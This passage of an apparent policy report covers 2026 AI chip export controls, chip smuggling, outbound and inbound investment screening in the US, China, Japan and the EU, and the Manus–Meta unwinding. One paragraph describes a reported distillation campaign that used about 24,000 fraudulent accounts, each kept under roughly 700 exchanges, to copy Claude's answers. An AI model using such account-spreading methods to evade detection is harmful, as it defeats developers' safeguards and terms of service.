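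The rule also adds a licence requirement for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because BIS sees a higher risk of chips being diverted from there. Companies based in the US, and their subsidiaries, are exempt as long as someone reports the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the American companies must file these reports monthly, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them.

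Some examples show how the two requirements fit together:

| Case | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys H100s to serve Malaysian hospitals | Yes, because Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| An American cloud company puts H100s in its own Malaysian data centre for European customers | No, with reporting |
| The American company plans to rent 2,000 of them to a Beijing AI laboratory | Yes, because of the use |
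| A data centre in Japan rents 500 H100s to Chinese developers | No; this is about 7.9 million TPP |
| The Japanese centre raises that to 1,000 | Yes; this is about 15.8 million TPP |
| A Chinese online shop rents 1,000 H100s in Japan only to recommend products | No, because the rule excludes commercial recommender systems |

An operator can't stay under the limit by dividing customers among several buildings if it runs the buildings as one system. Three Japanese sites that each rented 400 H100s to Chinese companies would each provide about 6.3 million TPP, below the limit. If the operator linked them to share work and copy data between sites, BIS would count them together, at about 19 million TPP.

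BIS normally exempts foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American parts. This rule has no minimum share, so it covers a foreign server with even one controlled chip.

#### The chip or the service?

Formally, the rule controls the export, re-export or transfer of chips, taking into account how they will be used at their destination. BIS did not withdraw its old advice and declare that renting out computing power is an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the earlier position but does not completely overturn it.

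In practice, the rule also covers the service. US export law treats a change in an item's use as a transfer, even if its location and owner stay the same. If a Japanese company bought its chips in 2024, when it had no Chinese customers, and signs up a large Chinese customer in 2027, it needs an American licence before it can provide the service. This applies whether or not the company was involved in the original export.

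A data centre that was already serving such customers when the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it carries on without one, it may "face future export restrictions". This penalty is unusual for a regulation but effective, because a data centre that can't buy new chips will be out of date in a few years. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals could be challenged.

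Because the rule applies through chip exports, it leaves out data centres in the US. A Chinese company can rent chips in Virginia without anyone exporting them, and the rule's summary refers to overseas data centres. The customer checks that the Commerce Department proposed for American cloud companies in January 2024 would have addressed such rentals more directly.

The US rule requires foreign cloud companies to make checks that their own governments may not require. Japan's trade ministry, for example, did not ask the companies whose AI chips it subsidised to check who rented them. Any of those companies with Chinese customers must now find out who owns those customers and how much computing power they use in total.

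#### How much the threshold allows

A limit of 760 H100s is far too low for training a frontier model. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But developers can do useful work with less computation. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. The run took about two months on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips and would take about five on 760.

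A laboratory could therefore still train a model like V3 in one overseas data centre without anyone needing a licence, if the centre had no other large Chinese customers. It could also rent from several unconnected data centres, though combining them for one training run would be hard. The rule should still constrain Chinese developers, because the cost of V3's final run excludes earlier experiments and they now train larger models.

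#### Who wrote it, and who could object

In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened before with a BIS rule. The phrase could mean that BIS wanted some distance from the rule.

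Companies had no formal chance to object before the rule took effect. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 Act to issue the 132-page rule without notice. The department will take comments until 19 January 2027, about a month before existing data centres need licences. Chinese customers who lose access have no obvious way to challenge a refusal.

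The same document removed the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, 18 months after the announcement. It also restored the 2023 country list, which includes the Gulf states, and made it harder for chip designers in countries subject to the licence requirement to have advanced chips made in foreign factories. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing for the whole country.

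### Have the chip controls worked?

The rule on renting is too new to have had measurable effects. More evidence exists on the effects of the older controls, though much of it comes from people with a stake in the conclusions.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Because the trade is hidden and the estimate relies on press reports and other public evidence, the range is more informative than the middle estimate.

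Criminal cases give a rough check on the lower estimate of 10,000 chips a year. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 they charged people connected to the server maker Super Micro over about $2.5 billion in sales to a company in Southeast Asia, which allegedly sent many of the servers on to China. At $300,000 to $500,000 for an eight-chip server, those sales covered 40,000 to 67,000 chips. If the allegations are right, the lower estimate was too low.

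Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. According to Nash, investigators are looking into whether companies rerouted chips illegally, and the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms.

No reliable total exists for rented chips, which companies could rent legally and had no duty to report. The planned ByteDance cluster in Malaysia suggests that a single customer could rent as much computing power as was smuggled in a year, by a mid-range estimate. Smuggling and renting both weakened the controls, but they took money and time. Smuggled servers come without the manufacturer's support, and renting may mean keeping staff or data abroad.

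Chinese developers have repeatedly said that they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, it wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the best closed models because it had been trained with less computing power. A month later Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could devote far more to research.

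*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented Nvidia chips. This is a worst-case forecast, and Moonshot has reasons to complain. DeepSeek's statement is harder to dismiss because it appeared in a technical report and pointed out a weakness in the company's own product.

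Nvidia has argued that the controls backfire. Huang said in May 2025 that they had failed, because Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% and the money was going to Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. The administration made a similar argument for selling the H200, saying that if Chinese developers keep using American chips, Huawei will have fewer customers and less money for research.

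Some of the evidence supports this. Beijing did not want companies to buy the H20 even after Washington allowed its sale, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that it had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. The controls gave Chinese officials a good reason to distrust American suppliers. The US also tried to limit demand for Huawei's chips outside China. In May 2025 BIS warned that using them anywhere in the world risked breaking US law, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes.

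However, China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first general rule on AI chips, and it would probably have supported Huawei anyway. China's chipmakers have also been short of advanced equipment, which the US and its allies restrict separately. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's leading chip had a TPP of about 12,800, so 200,000 of them would equal about 160,000 H100s, a little less than the US approved for G42 and Humain together. Kessler was defending his own policy, and some industry analysts gave much higher figures because Huawei had stockpiled TSMC-made parts.

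The controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them, and would probably have had a larger effect if renting chips had required a licence from the start. The argument that controls help Chinese chipmakers by raising demand for their chips is strongest for chips that Chinese factories can nearly match. It is weaker for the H200 and Blackwell, because Chinese companies could not make enough chips to replace them, whatever the demand.

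### Congress and the defence bill

Many members of Congress want to take some of these decisions away from the administration. Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" that China exploits in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats pressed President Trump on chip exports when he met Xi Jinping in September. Republicans have also been critical, although the chair of the House committee on China welcomed the November rule.

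The main vehicle is the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three measures to it, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. They are:

- **The AI Overwatch Act**, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
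- **The Chip Security Act**, which would require exporters to build in a way of checking where an advanced chip is.
- **The MATCH Act**, which would press allies such as the Netherlands to match American controls on chipmaking equipment.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person whose agreement the measures needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he agreed on 3 December. Faisal expected the text of the bill within days. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) also reports his agreement. Congress had not passed the bill by 5 December.

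The ban on Blackwell sales would change current practice little, because the January rule already excludes those chips from case-by-case review. It would, however, prevent the administration from changing its mind, which it did three times between April 2025 and January 2026. Location checks could have a larger effect, because BIS officials currently have to rely on documents or a visit to learn whether a server is still in Kuala Lumpur. A chip's reply to a signal from a known nearby server can show that the chip is not in Shanghai. BIS suggested this method to data centres under the Diffusion Rule.

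### What protects model weights

The November rule also deleted the Diffusion Rule's unenforced entry for model weights, so the control list no longer has a category for the weights of the most capable models. Unpublished weights would now usually fall into EAR99, the class for ordinary goods. Companies can send most EAR99 items to most countries without a licence. The restrictions on listed buyers and forbidden uses still apply, and BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single developer, as it did for two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

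Theft of weights is a bigger worry than open transfers, and licence requirements don't stop it. A national security memorandum in June 2026 relied on voluntary protocols to protect weights. Developers have good commercial reasons to follow them, since their weights are among their most valuable property and the government is a customer. But a developer that finds the protocols too expensive can ignore them without breaking any law, so they fail the first of the four tests.

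#### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also get much of what it wants without the weights, through distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions, then trains its own model to give similar answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model usually breaks the terms of service.

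Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Checking accounts one at a time would therefore reveal little, and a developer has to notice related questions coming from thousands of accounts.

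Security rules for weights don't help against distillation, which uses the same interface that answers users' questions. Even the Diffusion Rule allowed that interface, because developers earn their money through it. Export law also has trouble with distillation because, as BIS reasoned in its cloud opinions, the customer receives answers and the software stays where it is.

So far the US government has mostly helped companies to defend themselves. In April 2026 the White House science office accused organisations based in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. It promised to share information about these campaigns with developers and to look at ways to hold foreign companies responsible. Members of Congress have proposed sanctions. A sanction or an Entity List designation would be binding, but the government would have to show which company was behind the accounts used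 for the copying.

Developers' contracts currently restrict access more than the law requires. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they are based. US export law did not require this for services used over a network, and a customer who thinks the decision is wrong can only complain to Anthropic.

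## 2025 and 2026: governments screen money entering and leaving AI companies

Anthropic refuses to serve companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, a test similar to one the US Treasury already applied to American investors. Since 2 January 2025, the Treasury's outbound investment rule has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on chips, quantum technology or AI. The US had long screened foreign money coming in, but according to A&O Shearman's *Navigating the evolving U.S. national security investment landscape* (2026), this was the first time it had broadly regulated money going out for security reasons, apart from sanctions.

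### How the US rule sorts AI investments

The US outbound investment rule prohibits some deals and requires investors to report others within 30 days of closing. Unlike CFIUS, the Treasury doesn't normally review a deal before it closes. The investor has to work out which category a deal falls into, and faces penalties for getting it wrong.

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, and includes any software or hardware that uses such a system. This definition would cover much of the software industry, so the rule narrows its coverage by what the system is for, how much computing power was used to train it, and who develops it.

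| Criterion | Investor must notify | Investor may not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or controlling robots; some systems with military or surveillance uses | Military, government intelligence or mass surveillance, if that is the system's only purpose or the developer intends it |
| Training compute | More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 10<sup>24</sup> if the training data is mainly biological sequences |
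| Developer | Any Chinese company that meets a test above | A company that meets any test in the table and is on the Entity List or certain other US lists |

The notification threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations is low. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took roughly three times as much computation. A cluster of 2,048 H800s, the size DeepSeek used for its V3 model, would pass the threshold in about a day and a half at 40% of peak speed. It would need nearly five months to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights.

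A company counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters, incorporation or main place of management in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It also counts, wherever it is based, if Chinese citizens, companies or public bodies together own at least half of it or hold at least half of the votes on its board. The rule leaves out Chinese citizens who hold a US green card. It includes some foreign parent companies that get more than half of their revenue or profit from Chinese companies doing the listed work.

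Besides buying shares, an American can trigger the rule by making a loan that comes with a board seat, forming a joint venture, or putting money into a foreign fund that is likely to invest in Chinese technology. An American executive at a foreign fund must stay out of its decisions on prohibited deals.

However, the rule exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares. An American fund that could not invest in a Chinese developer while it was private may therefore be able to buy its shares after it lists. The Chinese developer MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

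### A fund buys into a Shanghai developer

Suppose a Californian venture fund wants to pay $20 million for 8% of a Shanghai start-up that makes a general-purpose chatbot. The start-up trained its best model with 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, the figure that DeepSeek reported for V3. The fund would work through these steps:

1. **Is the company Chinese?** Yes, because its headquarters is in Shanghai. If it moved its headquarters, registration and management to Singapore, it would still count as Chinese as long as Chinese founders and investors owned half of it.
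2. **What is the system for?** An ordinary chatbot has none of the listed purposes. If the start-up also sold a penetration-testing tool, the fund would have to notify the Treasury regardless of how much computation was involved. If the start-up intended the chatbot for the Chinese military, the fund could not invest.
3. **How much computation did training take?** The chips ran for about 10 billion seconds in total. At most, each does 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. At 40% of that speed, the total is about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Training with 8-bit numbers could double this, but it would still be under 10<sup>25</sup>.
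4. **Is the company on a list?** If it were on the Entity List, the fund could not invest.

The fund can therefore invest, but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing. If the start-up trains a new model a year later with three times as many chip-hours, the training will take about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the fund can keep its shares but can't buy more in the next funding round.

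The third step is the hardest, because only the start-up knows how much computation it used. The Treasury judges the fund by what the fund knew or could have learned through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". It considers what the fund asked, whether the fund sought guarantees in the contract, and whether it ignored evasive answers. If the fund finds out after closing that the model was over the limit, it has 30 days to tell the Treasury.

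### The COINS Act and the proposed ban

Congress put the programme into statute on 18 December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defence bill. It had previously rested on an executive order, which a president can revoke alone. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* notes that ending it would now effectively take an act of Congress. The law also funds more staff and requires the Treasury to look for deals that investors failed to report.

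The law extends the programme beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to Venezuela while Nicolás Maduro was in power, as Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains. It adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the list of technologies. The Treasury has 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to write new regulations, and the existing ones apply until then, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*.

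The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the main change for AI is that Americans could not invest in a covered company that develops any AI system. The proposal calls these "super intelligence" systems, as does the November rule on renting chips. It also adds biotechnology, using a power in the Act to add new technologies. Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reports that deals of $50,000 or less would be exempt, as would many purely financial investments such as stock purchases.

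The compute thresholds would disappear. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes this to the speed of progress, which makes it hard to identify advanced models with any single number. The Shanghai example supports that view, because under the present rule an American could buy a stake in the developer of a model as good as V3 as long as they notified the Treasury afterwards.

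But a flat ban also covers companies with no obvious military value. Rhodium Group reads the new definition as including anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots and self-driving cars. A small Shanghai company that makes a booking assistant for dentists would fall under the same ban as DeepSeek. The Treasury would also lose information, because investors would stop notifying it of deals with smaller AI companies, which it now monitors but doesn't prohibit.

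The effect of the existing rule is hard to measure. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications on chips and AI in the programme's first 21 months. That count omits deals that investors abandoned, because they had nothing to file. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, built V3 without American investors, so not every Chinese laboratory needed American money. The Treasury justifies the rule partly by the contacts and know-how that come with American investment, which could matter more to a young company than to an established one.

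The proposal would also make it harder for a company to stop counting as Chinese. It would cover a company if a Chinese person could direct its management, by contract or otherwise, even without half of the shares or board votes. It could treat the place where a company does most of its work as its main place of business, even if its formal headquarters are elsewhere. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury wants to avoid a repeat of the Manus case, when it struggled to justify reviewing the start-up's American investor.

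### China orders Meta to give up Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports with little supervision. Butterfly Effect, a company founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched it in March 2025. A month later, the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued Butterfly Effect at about $500 million, according to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (2026). Developers disagreed about how much of Manus was new and how much was a clever combination of other companies' models.

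That summer Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off staff in China. On 29 December 2025 it announced that it was joining Meta in a deal worth more than $2 billion. The deal closed that month, and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations when the Chinese government intervened, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it was assessing the purchase and would look at export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment rules. In late March, the press reported that some Manus executives could not leave China. On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, published a one-sentence notice. According to the English version from the state news agency Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition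 deal* (2026), the NDRC's investment review office prohibited the foreign investment and ordered the parties to "revoke the acquisition deal", without giving reasons.

#### The legal basis

The NDRC relied on the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since 2021, rather than on export controls. Many lawyers had expected China to use export controls, as it did in 2020 when it restricted the technology behind TikTok's recommendations. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a Beijing lawyer's analysis for the International Bar Association, explains that under the Measures a foreign investor must file before it takes control of a business in an important sector such as key technologies or internet services. Control includes owning more than half of the company or being able to materially influence its decisions, staff, finances or technology. A review can take up to 105 business days,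 plus extensions, and the authorities can order the parties to restore the situation that existed before the deal.

Meta clearly gained control. It was less clear that it had invested in China, because an American company had bought a Singaporean one. But the Measures cover indirect investment, and TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) reports that two of the group's Beijing companies were still active. Meta had indirectly invested in them by buying their Singapore parent.

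TechNode also reports that the parties had not completed the required procedures for exporting technology and data. A case on those grounds would have had to identify which controlled technology had left China, and when. China probably used the investment rules instead because they required only a security concern about the deal as a whole and gave the NDRC a direct way to reverse it.

Zhou is inferring the government's motives, because the government did not publish any. He thinks it was worried about losing AI technology, data and engineers to an American rival, and that it saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese rules. In his account, the regulators put substance over form, so a company whose core technology was built in China by Chinese engineers would not become foreign just by relocating.

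#### Taking the deal apart

The order was binding in practice, although Meta is outside China and could in theory have ignored it. China had influence over the founders and their Chinese affiliates, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. The US government did not defend Meta. Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* suggests that American officials found it hard to protest because some had also been uneasy about the deal.

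In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early investors planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion. They included the Chinese technology group Tencent and HSG, formerly the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

Separating the data was harder than transferring the shares. On 11 August, Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created since 29 December, the day of the Meta announcement, and gave them until 23 August to back it up. ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had to comply with rules "in specific parts of the world". By September, Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent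 operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

The Manus order is one of the clearest cases of an economic security law changing what an AI company did. It addressed the risk of a rival state gaining technology and talent, not whether Manus was safe to use. It also fails the test of contestability, because China's Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final. The parties could not appeal, and the one-sentence order gave them little to dispute.

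#### What founders could learn from it

Chinese founders had often moved their companies to Singapore to attract American investors and buyers. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls the order the first publicly confirmed use of China's review to unwind a cross-border AI deal, and warns American venture funds about other companies with Chinese origins in their portfolios. Funds have less reason to invest in a company they can't sell to an American buyer.

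Moving abroad also doesn't ensure that American funds can invest. A company might have its headquarters in Singapore, most of its engineers in Beijing, and founders from China who own 45% and hold two of the five board seats, but run the company under a contract with the other shareholders. It might not count as Chinese under the present US rule, but it probably would under the Treasury's proposal, so American funds could not invest. China would probably treat it as Chinese too, and could block its sale to an American company. Founders who want American money now have a strong reason to start abroad, before they have built anything in China that the Chinese government might want to keep.

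China may tighten the rules further. Geopolitechs cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that the government was considering requiring leading technology companies, including AI start-ups, to get approval before accepting American investment. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) describes how the securities regulator is pressing companies going public in Hong Kong to list the Chinese company itself instead of an offshore holding company, which would keep more of the business under Chinese law.

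### What CFIUS did in 2025

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens incoming investment, publishes far more than its Chinese counterpart, though little of it is about AI. CFIUS completed work on 347 transactions in 2025, 207 filed as full notices and 140 as short declarations, according to its annual report to Congress. It opened in-depth investigations into 114 of the notices.

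Companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them, usually to gain time to consider the committee's conditions. They abandoned the other ten deals, seven of them over security concerns. The President blocked two deals, including the Chinese company Suirui's purchase of Jupiter Systems, which makes display equipment. A&O Shearman reports that the Justice Department later sued both companies for failing to separate in time.

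Model developers would most likely appear under computer systems design, software publishing or scientific research. These industries had 52 notices in 2025, but most presumably came from companies that don't develop AI models. Notices for semiconductor and related component makers are easier to identify, and rose from 4 in 2024 to 17 in 2025.

CFIUS can't normally confirm that a company has filed, so the public learns about AI cases from the companies or the press. The best-known cases involve chips. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the US government had made a fund owned by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip start-up backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman. A second case delayed the stock market listing of Cerebras, another AI chip company, whose largest customer and investor was G42. The two companies changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares,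 and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared it. No comparable case against an investor in a leading model developer seems to have become public.

In February 2025 President Trump told CFIUS to create a fast track for investors from allied countries and to tighten restrictions on China. The Treasury began a pilot programme that collects information from regular investors before they have a deal to file, and in its *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) it asked for views on a permanent version. State-owned funds that invest often would benefit most if they qualify.

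### Gulf money in American laboratories

Funds owned by Gulf governments have become important investors in American AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by the same national security adviser who oversees G42, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI.

Few of these stakes are likely to need a review. Government ownership triggers a mandatory filing only when the investor gets at least 25% of the votes. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in its February 2026 funding round. At that valuation, a sovereign fund that invested $2 billion would have owned about 0.5%, and a 25% stake would have cost $95 billion.

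CFIUS can still review a smaller stake in a sensitive business if the stake comes with a board seat or access to technical information. A foreign fund can avoid this by accepting shares without those rights, or by investing through an American venture fund whose managers make the decisions. The duty to file with CFIUS depends partly on the export control list, so when BIS deleted the Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights in November 2026, it also removed one reason for a laboratory's foreign investors to file.

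Qatar's fund joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025, but CFIUS's report for that year lists no notices from Qatari investors and only one declaration. Investors from the UAE filed 18 notices and six declarations, more than those from most of the US's European allies, though these counts cover all industries.

A stake in a data centre company is more likely to need a review than a small stake in an AI laboratory. In October 2025 a group that included MGX agreed to pay about $40 billion for Aligned Data Centers. CFIUS has long reviewed deals that give an investor control of a business with physical infrastructure. A 0.5% stake in a laboratory may give the investor more valuable connections without any of the legal rights that the committee looks for.

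#### Should laboratories take it?

The main argument for accepting Gulf investment is that frontier AI is extremely expensive. In a July 2025 message to staff that Wired published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that investors in the region had more than $100 billion available and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He had earlier opposed taking money from the Gulf and still disliked the idea of enriching authoritarian governments, so he favored investment that gave the investors no control.

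Turning away Gulf money could also help Chinese developers. The Aramco fund that had to sell its stake in Rain AI later joined a funding round for Zhipu, one of China's leading model developers. Gulf investment in an American laboratory may give Washington some extra influence in the region, as the chip licences did.

Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues against relying on this money. Foreign governments have promised about half of the $10.5 trillion in investment pledged to the US since 2025, including $1.4 trillion from the UAE and $1.2 trillion from Qatar. Rostoum argues that sovereign funds seek long-term exposure to the technologies that will determine economic power, that complex ownership can hide ties to China, and that private companies with such investors now supply the American military. The totals cover every industry, and Rostoum accepts that some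 of the money may never arrive.

The disagreement is about whether an investor without formal rights can influence a laboratory. Amodei conceded in his message that it can, because a company that expects to need more money has a reason to keep its investors happy. CFIUS cannot put conditions on that kind of influence. The influence is probably weak when many investors compete to buy shares, as they did in Anthropic's recent rounds, and stronger when the investing government also hosts the laboratory's data centres or would be hard to replace in a downturn.

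Investing in several competitors at once raises a different concern. MGX has stakes in three rival laboratories. CFIUS lists repeated investments in a single sector among the factors it considers, but it can weigh them only when one of the deals falls within its jurisdiction. If every state-owned stake in a frontier developer had to be reported, the government would at least know how much of the industry these funds own, even without a power to block the investments.

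### Japan's screening law

Japan screens incoming investment through the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act (FEFTA). A foreign investor that wants to buy into a company in a designated industry must notify the government beforehand and wait, normally for up to 30 days. The government can then recommend or order changes or stop the deal. Through 2025 it had formally blocked only one deal, a British fund's 2008 plan to increase its stake in the electricity company J-Power.

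A reform that took effect in 2020 lowered the threshold for the duty to notify from 10% of a listed company's shares to 1%. For unlisted companies, which include most AI start-ups, buying a single share can trigger the duty. The government softened the change by exempting many investors who promise not to take a board seat, seek the sale of important businesses or obtain secret technology. State-owned investors usually can't use the exemption.

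Notifications rose from about 600 in the year to March 2019 to almost 2,000 the following year and more than 2,000 the year after, according to Finance Ministry figures. The main cause was probably the government's decision in August 2019 to add software and information services to the designated industries. The lower threshold can't explain most of the rise, because it did not apply until the third of those years.

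That decision also brought most AI companies under screening. FEFTA has no separate category for frontier AI, so a Tokyo developer of large models falls under the same headings as an ordinary software business. A company that rents out GPUs would usually count as an information services business. The screening therefore does not distinguish the companies that matter most for security.

The law also covers ownership more than operations. A foreign company must normally notify the government before it sets up a Japanese subsidiary to run a data centre. The subsidiary could then probably add thousands of AI chips or take on a new foreign customer without another review. Under the Economic Security Promotion Act, the government can review equipment that a bank or power company installs, so whether that review covers a data centre depends on who uses it.

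#### The 2026 amendment

Japan's Diet amended FEFTA on 29 May 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Japan's Foreign Investment Law* (2026), the amendment will take effect on a date the Cabinet chooses, within a year of promulgation. The amendment extends screening to purchases made abroad. A foreign investor may have to notify Japan before buying at least half of a foreign company that owns shares in a designated Japanese business.

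The ownership threshold for filing depends on the investor. Suppose a foreign buyer acquires all of a Singapore company that owns 3% of a Japanese GPU cloud provider. An ordinary investor would not have to file, because the rule is expected to apply to it only if the Singapore company owns at least half of the Japanese one. A "high-risk" investor, such as a sovereign wealth fund or a company that its government can compel to help with intelligence gathering, might have to file, because its threshold may be as low as 1%. The Cabinet still has to define who is high-risk, which will determine how Japan treats Gulf funds.

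The government will also be able to enforce conditions more directly. At present, an investor that agrees to conditions usually withdraws its notification and files a new one. Under the amendment, it can revise the original. If the government accepts a revision on day 25 of a 30-day wait, the wait ends 14 days later, on day 39. If an investor later breaks its promises, the government can order it to sell its shares. For example, if a foreign owner of a Japanese model developer promised not to move the weights abroad and then did, the government could force a sale.

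Another part of the amendment, which the press and many lawyers call a Japanese CFIUS, requires the Finance Ministry and the ministry for the industry to ask for the views of the Prime Minister, the foreign minister and other relevant agencies before ordering changes to a deal. These ministries will still make the decision, and there will be no committee with its own staff and powers. The National Security Secretariat and the Defence Ministry, which previously had only an informal role, will now have a legal one. Greenberg Traurig expects little immediate change for investors, though the new process may signal stricter reviews.

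Some AI companies may no longer be covered by the system. The advisory report behind the amendment suggested narrowing the range of IT industries that the government designates for cybersecurity reasons, so that officials can concentrate on real security concerns. Whether model developers remain covered will depend on how the government redraws the list.

### The EU's revised regulation

The EU's 2019 investment screening regulation lists AI among the technologies that governments may consider when they review a deal, but it does not require them to review any deals. When a deal takes place in one member state, the other member states and the Commission can comment on it.

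In December 2025 the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on a stricter version of the EU's rules for screening foreign investment. Every member state would have to screen investments in a common minimum list of sensitive areas that includes AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. The country receiving the investment would still make the final decision. Governments would have 18 months to prepare after the regulation enters into force, so it can't bind them before the middle of 2027.

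The revision also covers buyers that are based in the EU but owned by a company outside it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the 2019 regulation generally did not cover such buyers, in a case where Hungary had tried to block one from acquiring a gravel company. Under the new version, an American or Chinese group that bought a German AI developer through a Dutch subsidiary would face the same review as if it had bought the company directly.

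The new regulation would have less effect on how Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known model developer, raises money. Mistral's largest outside investor is ASML, a Dutch maker of chip equipment, which bought about 11% in September 2025. The regulation would not apply to ASML, an EU company without a foreign owner. American venture funds hold smaller stakes, and France generally requires approval for a non-EU investor in an unlisted company only if the investor takes control or passes 25% of the votes. A sale of Mistral to an American company would need French approval even without the regulation. The regulation would matter more for a developer in a member state that has screened few technology deals, where the government might otherwise let such a sale through without reviewing it.

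## February to September 2026: US supply-chain law applied to Anthropic

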